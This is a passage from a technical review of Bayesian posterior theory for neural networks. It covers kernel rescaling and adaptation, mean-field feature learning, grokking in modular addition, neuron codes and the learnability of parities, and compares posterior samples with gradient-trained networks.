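The proportional limit keeps α = n/N fixed while both numbers grow. Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky solved it for deep linear networks in 2021, and Helias and colleagues give a short derivation. With one hidden layer, they fix the output weights and average over the hidden weights. The outputs are then Gaussian with covariance QK, where

Q = (1/N) Σ_i a_i².

The output weights therefore affect the distribution of the network's outputs only through the single number Q. Under the prior, Q has probability roughly proportional to exp(−(N/2)(Q − 1 − log Q)), so it stays close to 1 in a wide network. The likelihood of the labels has an exponent of order n. Since n and N now grow together, neither side wins automatically. For negligible label noise and an invertible K, the most probable Q satisfies

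Q² − (1 − α)Q − αr = 0, with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

The number r measures how large the labels are compared with their expected size under the prior, and it averages 1 for labels drawn from the prior. If r = 4, Q is 1.03 with one example per hundred hidden units, 1.23 with one per ten, and 2 with one per unit. If r = 1, Q is 1 at any ratio of examples to hidden units.

This is a limited kind of learning. The averaged prediction becomes

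Qk(x)ᵀ(QK + σ²I)⁻¹y,

which equals the infinite-width prediction with label noise σ²/Q in place of σ². For the averaged prediction, rescaling the kernel is therefore the same as dividing the temperature of the likelihood by Q. If there is no label noise, Q cancels completely and affects only the spread of the samples' predictions, whose variance it multiplies.

Later authors extended the rescaling to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer by treating the hidden activations as if they were jointly Gaussian and using the same equations, with the nonlinear network's kernel as K. Deep linear networks have one scaling factor per layer, and the kernel is multiplied by the product of these factors.

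### Why mean-field scaling changes the kernel's shape

Mean-field scaling shrinks the outputs of random networks by a factor of √N. A label of 1 is then as surprising as a label of √N would be under standard scaling, so yᵀ(K̂ + σ²I)⁻¹y effectively gains a factor of N. The likelihood can therefore have an effect comparable to the prior's even when the number of examples is fixed and the width is infinite.

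For this to work, the label noise has to shrink as the width N grows, with σ² = s/N for some constant s. If the noise stayed fixed, the noise term would account for the labels, and a very wide network's outputs would stay near zero. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) describes this sensitivity to noise as a limitation of mean-field scaling, but adds that vanishing noise is not unrealistic, since the noise in ordinary training also decreases over time.

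The two-input example shows what happens to the kernel. Let 2k be the squared distance between the two hidden representations, averaged over units. Under the prior, k = 1. Changing it costs (N/2)(k − 1 − log k) in log probability, and failing to change it costs N/k, because labels of opposite sign are improbable when the representations are close together. The sum of the costs is lowest when

k² − k − 2 = 0,

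so k = 2 at every large width. The posterior kernel has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. If both labels had been +1, the off-diagonal entry would have been +0.5. The hidden layer therefore represents inputs with the same label as more similar and inputs with opposite labels as less similar. No single rescaling of the prior kernel could do this, because its off-diagonal entry is zero.

Researchers can make the output weights smaller still. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that van Meegen and Sompolinsky used a variance of 1/N³ for these weights in their work on which neurons respond to which classes. Their results describe posterior samples under that prior and may not hold for standard scaling.

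### The self-consistency loop

In a nonlinear network, the representations and the outputs have to be worked out together. Each neuron responds to the errors of the whole network, and those errors depend on all the neurons. In a very wide network one neuron has a negligible effect on the total, so every neuron faces the same errors, and the neurons become independent draws from a common distribution. For mean-field scaling with two layers, four equations determine that distribution:

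1. The output gives an error at each training example, Δ_μ = y_μ − f(x_μ).
2. The errors set a potential for a single neuron, V(a, w) = −(1/s) Σ_μ Δ_μ a φ(w · x_μ).
3. The potential reweights the prior, p(a, w) ∝ π(a, w) exp(−V(a, w)).
4. The average neuron gives the output, f(x) = E_p[a φ(w · x)].

The potential V comes from the loss. A neuron adds aφ(w · x)/N to the output, and with noise s/N this changes the total loss by V plus a term of order 1/N. Neurons that reduce the remaining errors have a negative V, so they become more probable. To solve the equations, one guesses the output, works through the four steps, and repeats with the new output until it stops changing, usually changing the output only a little each time to avoid overshooting.

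The linear example can be solved by hand. Let u = (w₁ − w₂)/√2, where w₁ and w₂ are a neuron's responses to the two inputs. With errors of +Δ and −Δ, the potential is −γau, where γ = √2Δ/s. Under the reweighted distribution,

E[au] = γ/(1 − γ²) and E[u²] = 1/(1 − γ²).

The output for the first input is E[au]/√2. For it to equal the label, γ must be 1/√2, which gives E[u²] = 2, the same doubling as before. As the noise constant s goes to zero, the error Δ does too, but Δ/s approaches 0.5, so the potential does not vanish when the network fits the data perfectly.

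The same steps explain the Gaussian-process limit. Under standard scaling with fixed noise, the potential has an extra factor of 1/√N, so it disappears at infinite width and the neurons keep their prior distribution. The output is √N times the average neuron's contribution, which exactly offsets that factor and leaves

f(x) = (1/σ²) Σ_μ K(x, x_μ)Δ_μ.

Replacing Δ_μ by y_μ − f(x_μ) and solving for f gives the Gaussian-process prediction.

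### An abrupt transition and a few specialised neurons

Replacing the other neurons by their average is called a mean-field approximation. Despite the shared name, it can be used with either scaling, and it is not exact at finite width. In their 2025 paper on a simple mean-field model of feature learning, Niclas Göring, Mingard and colleagues tested it on ReLU networks with 512 hidden units and 35 inputs. The target was the product of four of the inputs, and a fixed kernel needs very many examples for this kind of task.

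Let m be the amount of the target function present in the network's output, from 0 to 1. In the simplest case the loop reduces to

m = ω(1 − m), or m = ω/(1 + ω),

where ω grows with the average squared correlation between a neuron's activation and the target. With a fixed kernel, ω does not depend on m, and m rises smoothly as the noise falls. When neurons can adapt, a larger m goes with better-aligned neurons, which raises ω and so raises m again. This feedback makes learning start abruptly. In both the theory and the sampled networks, m stayed near zero up to a critical number of examples and then jumped.

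After the jump, the test error of the sampled networks fell quickly, while the theory predicted a much slower improvement. Göring, Mingard and colleagues found that only 9 of the 512 neurons had become strongly aligned with the target, and that these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. The theory assumes that every neuron is drawn from the same distribution, and it predicts that all of them align slightly. They attribute the difference to competition between neurons. A neuron that happens to be well aligned reduces the error left for the others to correct, so the others stay closer to the prior. The result agrees with van Meegen and Sompolinsky's finding that a few neurons represent the task in ReLU networks.

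To include this effect, they gave the weights on each input their own adjustable prior variance. At large width, the variance for input j settles near the average of w_j² over neurons. If an input is useful, its weights grow, which raises their variance and lowers the penalty on them, so they grow further. The weights on useless inputs shrink by the same feedback. With this change, the theory closely matched the sampled networks' test error over a range of dataset sizes and noise levels, including a region where moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed.

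The change also affects how learning depends on the number of inputs, d. With unlimited data and a target that uses k of the inputs, learning starts when the noise variance falls below a threshold proportional to 1/√(dk) in the plain theory and to 1/√k in the corrected one. Ignoring constants, the plain theory's threshold is about 6 times lower with 35 inputs and about 32 times lower with 1,000. The proof assumes that the relevant weights are already slightly larger than the rest.

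The corrected theory uses a different prior from the sampled networks it describes, where every weight into the hidden layer had the same prior variance. Its success supports the claim that input selection is the missing effect, but the theory does not derive that effect from the original posterior. The tasks also suit the correction, because only a few inputs matter. Göring, Mingard and colleagues list deeper networks and less sparse tasks as open problems.

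### Kernel selection as a large deviation

The competition between −NΓ(K̂) and the likelihood is a large-deviation problem, in which an event that is rare under the prior dominates the posterior because it fits the data much better than typical events do. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026) developed this account for fully connected networks of any depth in *Beyond NNGP*. They divide the outputs by √N and multiply the log-likelihood by N, which is equivalent to mean-field scaling with label noise of variance 1/N. They prove that the most probable kernel then differs from the infinite-width prior kernel unless all the training labels are zero.

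They tested the theory numerically on networks with one hidden layer. For the prior, they drew ten million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256 and counted how often the output exceeded various thresholds. As the width grew, these frequencies approached the predicted exponential decay. For the posterior, they sampled ReLU networks with 128 hidden units, trained on six points of a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. At a new input well beyond the training points, the sampled outputs clustered around the value the theory predicted, with a mean of 1.936 and a standard deviation of 0.187. Under standard scaling, the mean was 1.879 and the standard deviation was 1.977.

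Most of that difference in spread comes from the change of scaling, not from feature learning. With a fixed kernel, the change would have left the mean at about 1.88 and divided the standard deviation by √128, giving 0.175. Adapting the kernel therefore shifted the mean by about 3% and made the spread slightly larger. Papagiannouli and colleagues chose this input because the two theories differ more there. The experiment confirms that the theory's predictions are computable, and accurate at moderate width, but kernel selection had a small effect on this task.

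### How rescaling and adaptation fit together

Learning multiplies the prior kernel by a number in one description and changes the kernel's shape in the other. Rubin and colleagues show that both descriptions follow from the same distribution over the network's outputs. The descriptions differ in which quantity researchers keep while averaging over everything else.

In a linear network with one hidden layer, averaging over the hidden weights first leaves the single number Q, while averaging over the output weights first leaves the whole table K̂. Under mean-field scaling, the two-input example gives Q = 2, so the rescaled kernel has 2 on the diagonal and 0 off it, while the actual hidden kernel has 1.5 and −0.5. Because the labels follow the pattern (+1, −1), the averaged prediction depends only on the kernel's value along that pattern. This value is 2 for both kernels, so they give the same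 averaged prediction.

Rubin and colleagues found that this agreement holds for the mean output of linear networks under either scaling, but not for the covariance of the outputs. In sampled networks under mean-field scaling, the covariance adapted to the directions that mattered for the task, and rescaling alone did not reproduce this. In nonlinear networks even the mean predictions can differ, because changing the kernel's shape can reduce the number of examples a task requires.

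Their own theory solves for the average error at each training example and covers the whole range from standard to mean-field scaling. In a test with 80 examples and 100 hidden units under mean-field scaling, it accurately predicted the average outputs of sampled networks on both training and test inputs, while the Gaussian process did not. Finding the most probable solution was enough for mean-field scaling, but standard scaling required corrections for random fluctuations. Standard scaling probably needs these corrections because each entry of K̂ varies by about 1/√N between random networks, much more than the shift of about 1/N that the labels cause.

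### One number per layer in deep networks

A theory that keeps the whole kernel becomes unwieldy in deep networks. With 1,000 examples and ten hidden layers, it requires solving for ten tables of a million entries each. Baglioni and colleagues reduce these to ten numbers with an approximation they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz.

A Wishart distribution describes the random table of similarities that results when N units have independent Gaussian activations. In a deep linear network, each layer's kernel has exactly this distribution once the previous layer's kernel is fixed. Baglioni and colleagues assume that fluctuations in nonlinear networks affect the output as if they were Wishart too. A useful property of the distribution is that, for any fixed list of numbers v, the ratio of vᵀK̂v to its average does not depend on v or on the data. Each layer therefore contributes only a random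 factor q_ℓ with mean 1, and the kernel for the outputs becomes

q₁q₂…q_L K_L,

where K_L is the infinite-width kernel for L hidden layers. The most probable factors minimise

Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ − log q_ℓ) + (1/N)[log det(I + K′/T) + yᵀ(TI + K′)⁻¹y],

where K′ is the rescaled kernel and T the temperature. The sum over layers keeps the factors near 1, and the remaining terms measure how well the rescaled kernel accounts for the labels.

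They compared the predictions with posterior samples from networks of up to about ten hidden layers, mostly with 200 units per layer. The tasks were telling zeros from ones in MNIST, telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and fitting a linear function of random inputs. The infinite-width theory became less accurate with more layers and with more examples per unit, while the ansatz stayed close to the sampled errors in most cases. For networks with S-shaped units and random inputs, the ansatz mispredicted the test loss by 5% to 8% at worst, when there were 2.5 examples per unit. At the same ratio and on the same data, ReLU networks began to depart from the ansatz's predictions beyond three layers.

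A different kind of failure appeared in ReLU networks with more than five layers on CIFAR-10, again at 2.5 examples per unit but at a lower temperature. The samplers first settled at the loss the theory predicted and appeared to have converged, in some runs for millions of steps. Then training and test loss dropped suddenly and never returned to their earlier level. Four sampling methods gave the same result, and the drop was more pronounced in larger networks. The theory had described a long-lived intermediate state instead of the final posterior. The convergence checks discussed earlier can therefore be misleading, since a sampler stopped before the drop would have seemed to confirm the theory.

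Baglioni and colleagues also compared the two scalings, using ReLU networks with four hidden layers and 1,000 images of cars and planes. Individual samples had a clearly lower test error under mean-field scaling. Nearly all of the improvement came from a smaller variance between samples, while the error of the averaged prediction was similar. The temperature also differed, at 0.1 under standard scaling and 0.1/N under mean-field scaling, so the smaller variance can't be attributed to the output weights alone.

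They conclude that the ratio of examples to width may matter more for finite networks than the choice between standard and mean-field scaling. They recommend that researchers compare theories of feature learning with a rescaled kernel as well as the infinite-width one, because rescaling explains much of the gap. This is a fair standard for fully connected networks on tasks like these. It is less convincing for the product of four inputs, where Göring, Mingard and colleagues found that performance depended on which inputs the network selected. In convolutional networks, the rescaling has more structure, because a table of numbers weights the similarities between image patches.

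A kernel can also predict the test error well without capturing the representations. In the mean-field networks with 4,000 units per layer, the kernel of the last hidden layer had a clear block pattern, with images of the same class much more similar to each other than to images of the other class. The rescaled kernel predicted the test error well but had no such pattern.

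## Whether posterior samples and trained networks learn the same representations

Since a kernel can predict the test error without capturing the representations, researchers have to compare the hidden layers directly.

Whether two networks have the same representations depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Suppose a layer of 100 units separates two classes. In one network, each class activates its own single unit at 10 and leaves the rest at 0. In another, each class activates its own 50 units at 1.41 and leaves the rest at 0. The kernel averages products of activations over the units, so in both networks it is 1 for two inputs of the same class and 0 for inputs of different classes, even though the first network relies on two neurons and the second on all 100. Comparing networks neuron by neuron is too strict, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function.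 It is better to compare which kinds of neurons occur and how often.

### Modular addition in a trained network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using weight decay and all the training data in every step, so there was no batch noise. The network soon fitted the training pairs but got most other pairs wrong. It became accurate on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed generalisation called grokking.

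The trained network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, let ω = 2πk/113. The first layer represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb. Later layers multiply these together and use identities such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).

The score for each answer c is then a sum of terms cos(ω(a + b − c)), one for each frequency. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113. With one frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer. For 50 + 80, the correct answer is 17. If all five terms had equal weight, 17 would score 5 and 18 would score about −2.

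Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Keeping only the five frequencies in its outputs lowered the loss by 70%. The network did worse than random guessing when they removed the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency. The mechanism began to form long before test accuracy rose, and weight decay then removed the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the network never generalised.

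The mechanism also appears in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same identities in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that added numbers shown in pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extended the explanation to multiplication. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, and the trained transformer applied the same mechanism to the exponents.

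### Modular addition in the posterior

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) approached the task from the other side in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They calculated what single neurons look like in the posterior of a very wide network. Each hidden unit in their network adds one weight for a to one weight for b, then squares the sum. If the weights follow waves with angles α and β, squaring produces the product

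2cos(ωa + α)cos(ωb + β) = cos(ω(a + b) + α + β) + cos(ω(a − b) + α − β).

The first term on the right depends only on a + b. The output layer can keep this term and cancel the other by combining units with different angles.

A Gaussian process has no such neurons. Its kernel treats two pairs as similar only if they share a number in the same position, so 3 + 5 is no more similar to 2 + 6, which has the same sum, than to 2 + 7. The Gaussian process therefore needs nearly the whole addition table as training data, which corresponds to the memorising phase of the theory.

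To find when neurons change, let q be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights, taken to be equal for both inputs. The posterior probability of q is proportional to exp(−S), with

S = p(q − gq² + γq³/3) and g = 2σ_a²p²r²/(Nσ⁴).

Here p is the modulus, N the width, σ² the label noise and σ_a²/N the prior variance of the output weights. The number r is the share of the target the network has not yet learned. The term q comes from the Gaussian prior, which penalises any use of the frequency. The term −gq² measures how much the neuron helps reduce the remaining error. It is quadratic because the useful product arises only when both sets of weights contain the wave. The last term is an extra penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit.

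A weak wave therefore raises S above its value at q = 0, while a strong one can lower it. S has one minimum at q = 0 and, once g is large enough, another at a large q. The two are equally deep when g = 2√(γ/3). In the example that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel calculated, with p = 401 and γ = 0.0001, this happens at g ≈ 0.0115 and q ≈ 173. If g is 1% lower, the state with the wave is less probable than the state without it by a factor of about e^1400. The transition is first-order because the second minimum is far from q = 0, so neurons jump to the new state instead of moving there gradually.

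When some neurons jump, they reduce the error r, which lowers g and keeps the rest from jumping. The two states therefore coexist over a range of noise levels, as droplets coexist with vapour. In the example, this mixed phase begins when σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, when the network has learned about 30% of the target.

The predicted weight distribution has a simple form. For each frequency, a neuron's weights either contain almost none of it or contain it at the fixed strength of the second minimum, with random angles. If S* is the value of S at that minimum, the probability that the frequency is present is

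4e^(−S*) / (1 + 4e^(−S*)).

This is 2.6% at S* = 5, 80% at S* = 0 and 99.8% at S* = −5.

### How closely the two accounts of addition agree

Both accounts describe neurons with periodic weights, combined through trigonometric identities. The calculation produced this result without anyone first inspecting a trained network, which strongly supports using the posterior as a guide. But the two studies differ in almost every detail of the setup.

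| | Trained network | Posterior calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One-layer transformer with ReLU units | Two-layer network with squaring units |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Modulus | 113 | 401 |
| Training pairs | 30% of all pairs | All pairs |
| Noise in training | None | Gaussian |
| Penalty on weights | Weight decay | Gaussian prior and an extra sixth-power penalty |

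Vaintrob and Greenspan say experiments have verified the posterior account to extremely high precision. But for modular addition, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel report only a calculation. They compare its result with trained networks of the same architecture that Andrey Gromov studied, and find that the waves have the same form. They sampled networks only for their paper's other task, which involves a cubic function.

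We also learn less about grokking from this calculation than the paper's title suggests. The training set contains every pair, so there are no unseen sums on which the network could fail. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel acknowledge that their approximation hides the gap between training and test performance. They cause the transition by lowering the noise, which has a similar effect to adding data, so any prediction of how many training pairs are needed is indirect.

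Posterior samples and trained networks may also differ in how many frequencies their neurons use. The posterior treats all frequencies alike, because multiplying every number by a constant modulo a prime rearranges the frequencies without changing the task. A very wide posterior sample should therefore use all 200 frequencies available for p = 401. The transformer used only five of its 56. Architecture probably explains part of this difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work finding that simple feedforward networks trained on addition use all the available frequencies, whereas one-layer transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings also led to different circuits.

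The disagreement about single neurons is harder to dismiss. The extra penalty in the calculation applies to each frequency separately, so the frequencies in a neuron are independent. Taken literally, the formula implies that nearly every neuron contains nearly every frequency after the mixed phase, but most of the transformer's neurons had only one. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty on the weights themselves, but they needed a further approximation. Comparing posterior samples of a finite network that has squaring units with the same network trained by gradient descent would show whether the difference is real.

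### How neurons encode classes

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky compared the posterior with gradient training more directly, for classification. They describe each neuron by its code, the set of classes that activate it. They used mean-field scaling and a temperature near zero, and narrowed the prior on the output weights as the training set grew. In their main example, a network with 500 hidden units sorted 500 unrelated inputs into three classes, with half the inputs in one class and a quarter in each of the others.

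The kernels looked similar whichever nonlinearity the network used, but the neurons' responses differed. Linear networks had an analog code, in which every neuron responded to all three classes with varying strength. Networks with S-shaped units had a redundant code, in which large groups of neurons responded to the same classes. Most neurons responded to two of the three classes, and a small group responded to all three. In ReLU networks, the code was sparse. Three neurons each represented one class, and the other 497 carried almost no information about the task.

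Even the label values affected which classes neurons responded to. In the main example with S-shaped units, the label for "not in this class" was 0.5. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky lowered it to 0.1, neurons that responded to only one class appeared, and those that responded to all three disappeared.

They repeated the experiment with smaller networks of 100 units, removing the noise from Langevin dynamics but keeping the weight decay that corresponds to the prior, which leaves gradient descent on the same objective. With S-shaped units, it reached the same code as posterior sampling, with less variation between neurons, although from some starting weights a few neurons ended with a different code. With ReLU units, every run they tried ended with a less sparse code than the sampled networks. They suspect these runs got stuck in local minima that noise would have helped them escape.

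So gradient descent can produce the posterior's representation, but how closely it does so depends on the nonlinearity and the length of the run. A rough code appeared soon after the network fitted the data, then sharpened slowly as weight decay shrank the weights. A run that stops as soon as the training loss is low would therefore have only the rough version. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think these codes had gone unnoticed because few people make weight decay depend on the size of the training set. The agreement between trained networks and the posterior may therefore not extend to training with standard settings.

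Ordinary trained classifiers show a related pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, the last hidden layer gives nearly identical activations to all training inputs of a class, and the averages for different classes are equally far apart. In the sampled networks with S-shaped or ReLU units, the average activations had the same equal spacing, but individual activations varied around them. Neural collapse is also a weaker property than these codes, because rotating the activations would preserve the spacing but mix the neurons together, so the codes would no longer be visible.

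A clear code on the training set does not guarantee good predictions. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks with S-shaped units on 100 images from three CIFAR-10 classes. The networks had a redundant code on those images but not on test images. On handwritten digits, the code mostly carried over to new images.

### One predictor from the posterior and one from gradient flow

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) compare the two approaches in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*. They start from Langevin dynamics with weight decay, using a scaling that lets hidden layers learn at infinite width. The long-run distribution of these dynamics is the posterior, and without the noise they become ordinary gradient flow with weight decay.

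With squared loss, both lead to a prediction from a kernel that has adapted to the data. The posterior gives

Φ(x)ᵀ(Φ + λT I)⁻¹y,

where Φ is the kernel of the last hidden layer, T the temperature and λ the strength of the prior. Gradient flow gives

K(x)ᵀ(K + κλI)⁻¹y,

where λ is now the strength of weight decay and κ is a constant set by the architecture. K is the tangent kernel. It measures how far a small training step on one input would change the output for another, taking the weights of all layers into account.

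The two formulas are closer than they look. When gradient flow with weight decay comes to rest, the pull of weight decay on each output weight exactly balances the pull of the training errors. The output weights are then a weighted sum of the hidden activations on the training inputs. It follows that the same prediction can also be written as

Φ(x)ᵀ(Φ + λI)⁻¹y,

with Φ now the last-layer kernel that gradient flow has produced. Both methods therefore use their hidden representations in the same way, and any difference in their average predictions comes from the representations and the strength of regularisation.

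The linear network with two inputs from the previous section shows how the representations can differ. For labels of +1 and −1, its posterior kernel under mean-field scaling has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. Gradient flow with very weak weight decay ends at about 0.71 on the diagonal and −0.71 off it. The cosine similarity between the two inputs' representations is therefore −1/3 in the posterior and −1 under gradient flow. Both methods separate the inputs, but the posterior keeps the prior's random variation in directions the task does not use, while weight decay removes it under gradient flow. The two results get closer if the prior narrows as the temperature falls, as it does in Langevin dynamics with fixed weight decay.

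Lauditi and colleagues tested their predictors on networks with 5,000 hidden units that learned to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The posterior formula closely matched networks trained with noise, and the gradient-flow formula matched networks trained without it. Both had a lower test loss than kernels that do not adapt, except in a small range of training set sizes where adaptation caused overfitting. In both cases the hidden kernels grouped images by class, and stronger feature learning made the distribution of neuron inputs less Gaussian. These results show that the two methods learn in similar ways, but they don't measure how similar the representations are, because Lauditi and colleagues compared each predictor with its own type of network.

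The gradient-flow formula also failed without weight decay, because the starting weights kept affecting the result. The comparison is therefore limited to networks trained with strong enough regularisation, and for long enough, that their starting weights no longer affect the result.

Lauditi and colleagues also examined networks with five hidden layers, but only in the posterior. As they increased the strength of feature learning, the last hidden layer aligned with the labels first and earlier layers followed. The theory's equations gave kernels close to the measured ones, but the solver had started from slightly altered versions of the measured kernels. The test therefore shows that the measured kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but not that the solver would reach them from any starting guess.

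### Recurrent and feedforward networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, so when unrolled in time it looks like a deep feedforward network whose layers share weights. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer and colleagues calculate how this sharing affects the posterior.

Suppose the input arrives at the first step and the label applies only to the last. If the labels are small relative to the prior variances of the weights, recurrent and feedforward networks have the same kernels. Above a critical label size, the recurrent network's activations at different steps become correlated, while the feedforward network's do not. Unlike the transition in modular addition, this one is continuous, with the correlation growing from zero. Both networks still group the inputs in the same way at the last step and make similar predictions,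 so here too the outputs give little information about what happens inside the networks.

On sequences, the difference does affect predictions. Bauer and colleagues trained both networks to produce a wave, giving labels at only some time steps. The recurrent network needed few labels to fill in the missing steps. The feedforward network predicted values near zero at the unlabelled steps, because its posterior doesn't connect the activations there with those at labelled steps.

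Networks trained with Langevin dynamics agreed with the theory, and wider networks agreed more closely. This confirms that the theory describes the posterior, but Bauer and colleagues did not test it against plain SGD. They do connect it to ordinary training, where researchers have found that small starting weights lead to stronger feature learning. In this theory, a narrow prior has the same effect. When there is little noise, the weights fit the data long before they have time to spread over the prior, so the size of the starting weights and the width of the prior have similar roles.

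### Training neurons one at a time

Vaintrob and Greenspan directly tested the mean-field assumption that each neuron in a wide network responds independently to the combined effect of the others. They trained a wide two-layer network with two inputs and plotted each hidden neuron as a point whose coordinates were its two input weights. The points formed a clover-leaf shape.

Vaintrob and Greenspan then kept this network fixed as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each independently and from random starting weights. Together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network made only of them had nearly the same loss as the original. When they used a background closer to a Gaussian process, the new neurons did not reproduce its distribution, so the procedure does not guarantee a match.

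The experiment supports describing a wide network as a population of independent neurons in a shared environment. Theories of the posterior and of gradient flow both use this description, so the result does not favour either. The experiment also does not show that the posterior and gradient flow produce the same population, because it compares neurons trained together with neurons trained separately. Repeating the experiment with a background from SGD and new neurons sampled from the posterior would test this more directly.

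### Narrow and deep networks

Infinite-width theory can be wrong about a finite network even when that network's own posterior predicts the results of training well. The clearest example is neuron specialisation, as in Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's cubic task. The target there is the sum of a linear function and a smaller cubic function of the input's component along one direction. With 150 input dimensions, a Gaussian process would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. Sampled networks with 700 hidden units began to learn it with 3,000 examples, once some of their neurons had aligned with the target direction.

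Whether this happened depended on the width. In a separate experiment with 600 examples, networks of 2,800 units had no distinct group of aligned neurons. A group appeared at 1,400 units and became more prominent at 700. In the theory, this is because the data act more strongly on each neuron in a narrower network. The strength is proportional to 1/N, where N is the width, so it is four times larger at 700 units than at 2,800. At 700 units, the test loss also stayed high for a long time and then dropped sharply, as in grokking. A theory that takes the width to infinity without also changing the scaling of the weights would miss both effects.

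Göring, Mingard and colleagues found that the usual theory can miss specialisation even with mean-field scaling. Gradient training can also produce a different number of specialists from the posterior, as the less sparse ReLU codes show.

Depth causes further problems. The theory of sparse codes in ReLU networks covers only one hidden layer. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled networks with two, they found three specialised neurons in each layer as expected, but the remaining neurons in the second layer also carried some information about the classes. In networks with two hidden layers of S-shaped units, neurons in the last hidden layer kept their codes throughout sampling, while those in the first kept exchanging codes, although the overall set of codes stayed the same. A trained network shows only one assignment of codes to neurons, so its first layer can be compared with the posterior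 only as a whole population.

Vaintrob and Greenspan think mean-field theory can in principle describe mechanisms of any depth, but expect it to be less useful for those that depend strongly on depth. Language models probably contain many such mechanisms, since each of their dozens of layers can build on the results of the one before. The comparisons described here all use much smaller networks. The susceptibility experiments on language models sampled only near trained weights, so they cannot test whether the full posterior would favour the same representations.

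## What the posterior can learn that efficient training cannot

The comparisons so far used tasks that both training and posterior sampling can learn. But the posterior's definition does not depend on computing time. Guess and Check, which draws random networks until one fits the data, gives an exact posterior sample however long the search takes. The posterior may therefore learn a target from few examples even when no practical method can learn it.

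Computer scientists usually separate easy from hard problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input size d. They count polynomial growth, such as d³, as feasible and exponential growth, such as 2^d, as infeasible. For d = 50, d³ is 125,000 and 2^d is about 10¹⁵.

### Parities and fixed kernels

The parity of a set of bits, each +1 or −1, is their product. Suppose the inputs have 50 bits and the label is the parity of 10 of them. There are about 10.3 billion ways to choose the 10 bits, so identifying the right choice takes only about 33 bits of information. A wrong choice agrees with the label on half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits them all is below 1%.

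A fixed kernel, such as that of an infinitely wide network under standard scaling, needs vastly more data. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, x_i), one for each training input, so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions whatever the labels are. Different parities are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over all inputs. If there are M of them, a space of n dimensions can contain on average at most a fraction n/M of each, which leaves a mean squared error of at least

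1 − n/M.

A symmetric kernel treats all input positions alike, so with random inputs every parity of 10 bits is equally hard to learn. With a million examples, the kernel captures at most 0.01% of the target. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 9.2 billion examples, nearly as many as there are parities. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) shows that these limits hold even if the learner chooses all its training inputs in advance.

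Yet a small network can compute this parity. The number of −1s among the 10 bits has 11 possible values, and the label changes sign from each value to the next, so 10 hidden units that act as step functions are enough.

### Reduced entropy

Vaintrob and Hänni asked which targets a very wide network can learn under mean-field scaling, where the hidden layers still respond to the labels. They measure the difficulty of a target y by its reduced entropy,

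s(y, ε) = −(1/N) log π_N(L ≤ ε), in the limit of large N.

Here N is the width, π_N is the prior, and L is the mean squared error over all 2^d inputs, not just the training set. Reduced entropy measures how unlikely a network drawn from the prior is to be accurate, in nats per neuron (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the probability of drawing an accurate network is e^(−200N), the reduced entropy is 200.

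The division by N is needed because the output averages over all the neurons, so a large share of them must contribute to the target. This scaling also shows why infinite width is a problem for the usual theory. In the PAC-Bayes bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, the number of examples needed is proportional to the log improbability of a good fit. At a fixed reduced entropy, this number grows in proportion to the width, so the bound becomes useless for very wide networks.

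### The width theorem

Vaintrob and Hänni proved that very wide networks can nevertheless generalise from a moderate amount of data. Take a family of targets, one for each d, with values between −1 and 1. For networks of fixed depth, the following statements are equivalent:

1. At infinite width, posterior samples learn the targets from polynomially many random examples.
2. At some polynomial width, posterior samples learn the targets from polynomially many random examples.
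3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the targets.

"Learn" and "compute" here allow a small mean squared error that vanishes as d grows. All three statements hold if and only if the reduced entropy grows at most polynomially with d. A network with about 2^d hidden units can memorise all the inputs, so every target has a finite reduced entropy, and what matters is how fast that entropy grows with d.

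A network needs only about d hidden units to compute the parity of all d bits, so the third statement applies to it. Posterior samples can therefore learn this parity from polynomially many examples at infinite width. No fixed symmetric kernel can learn parities of, for example, half the bits from polynomially many examples.

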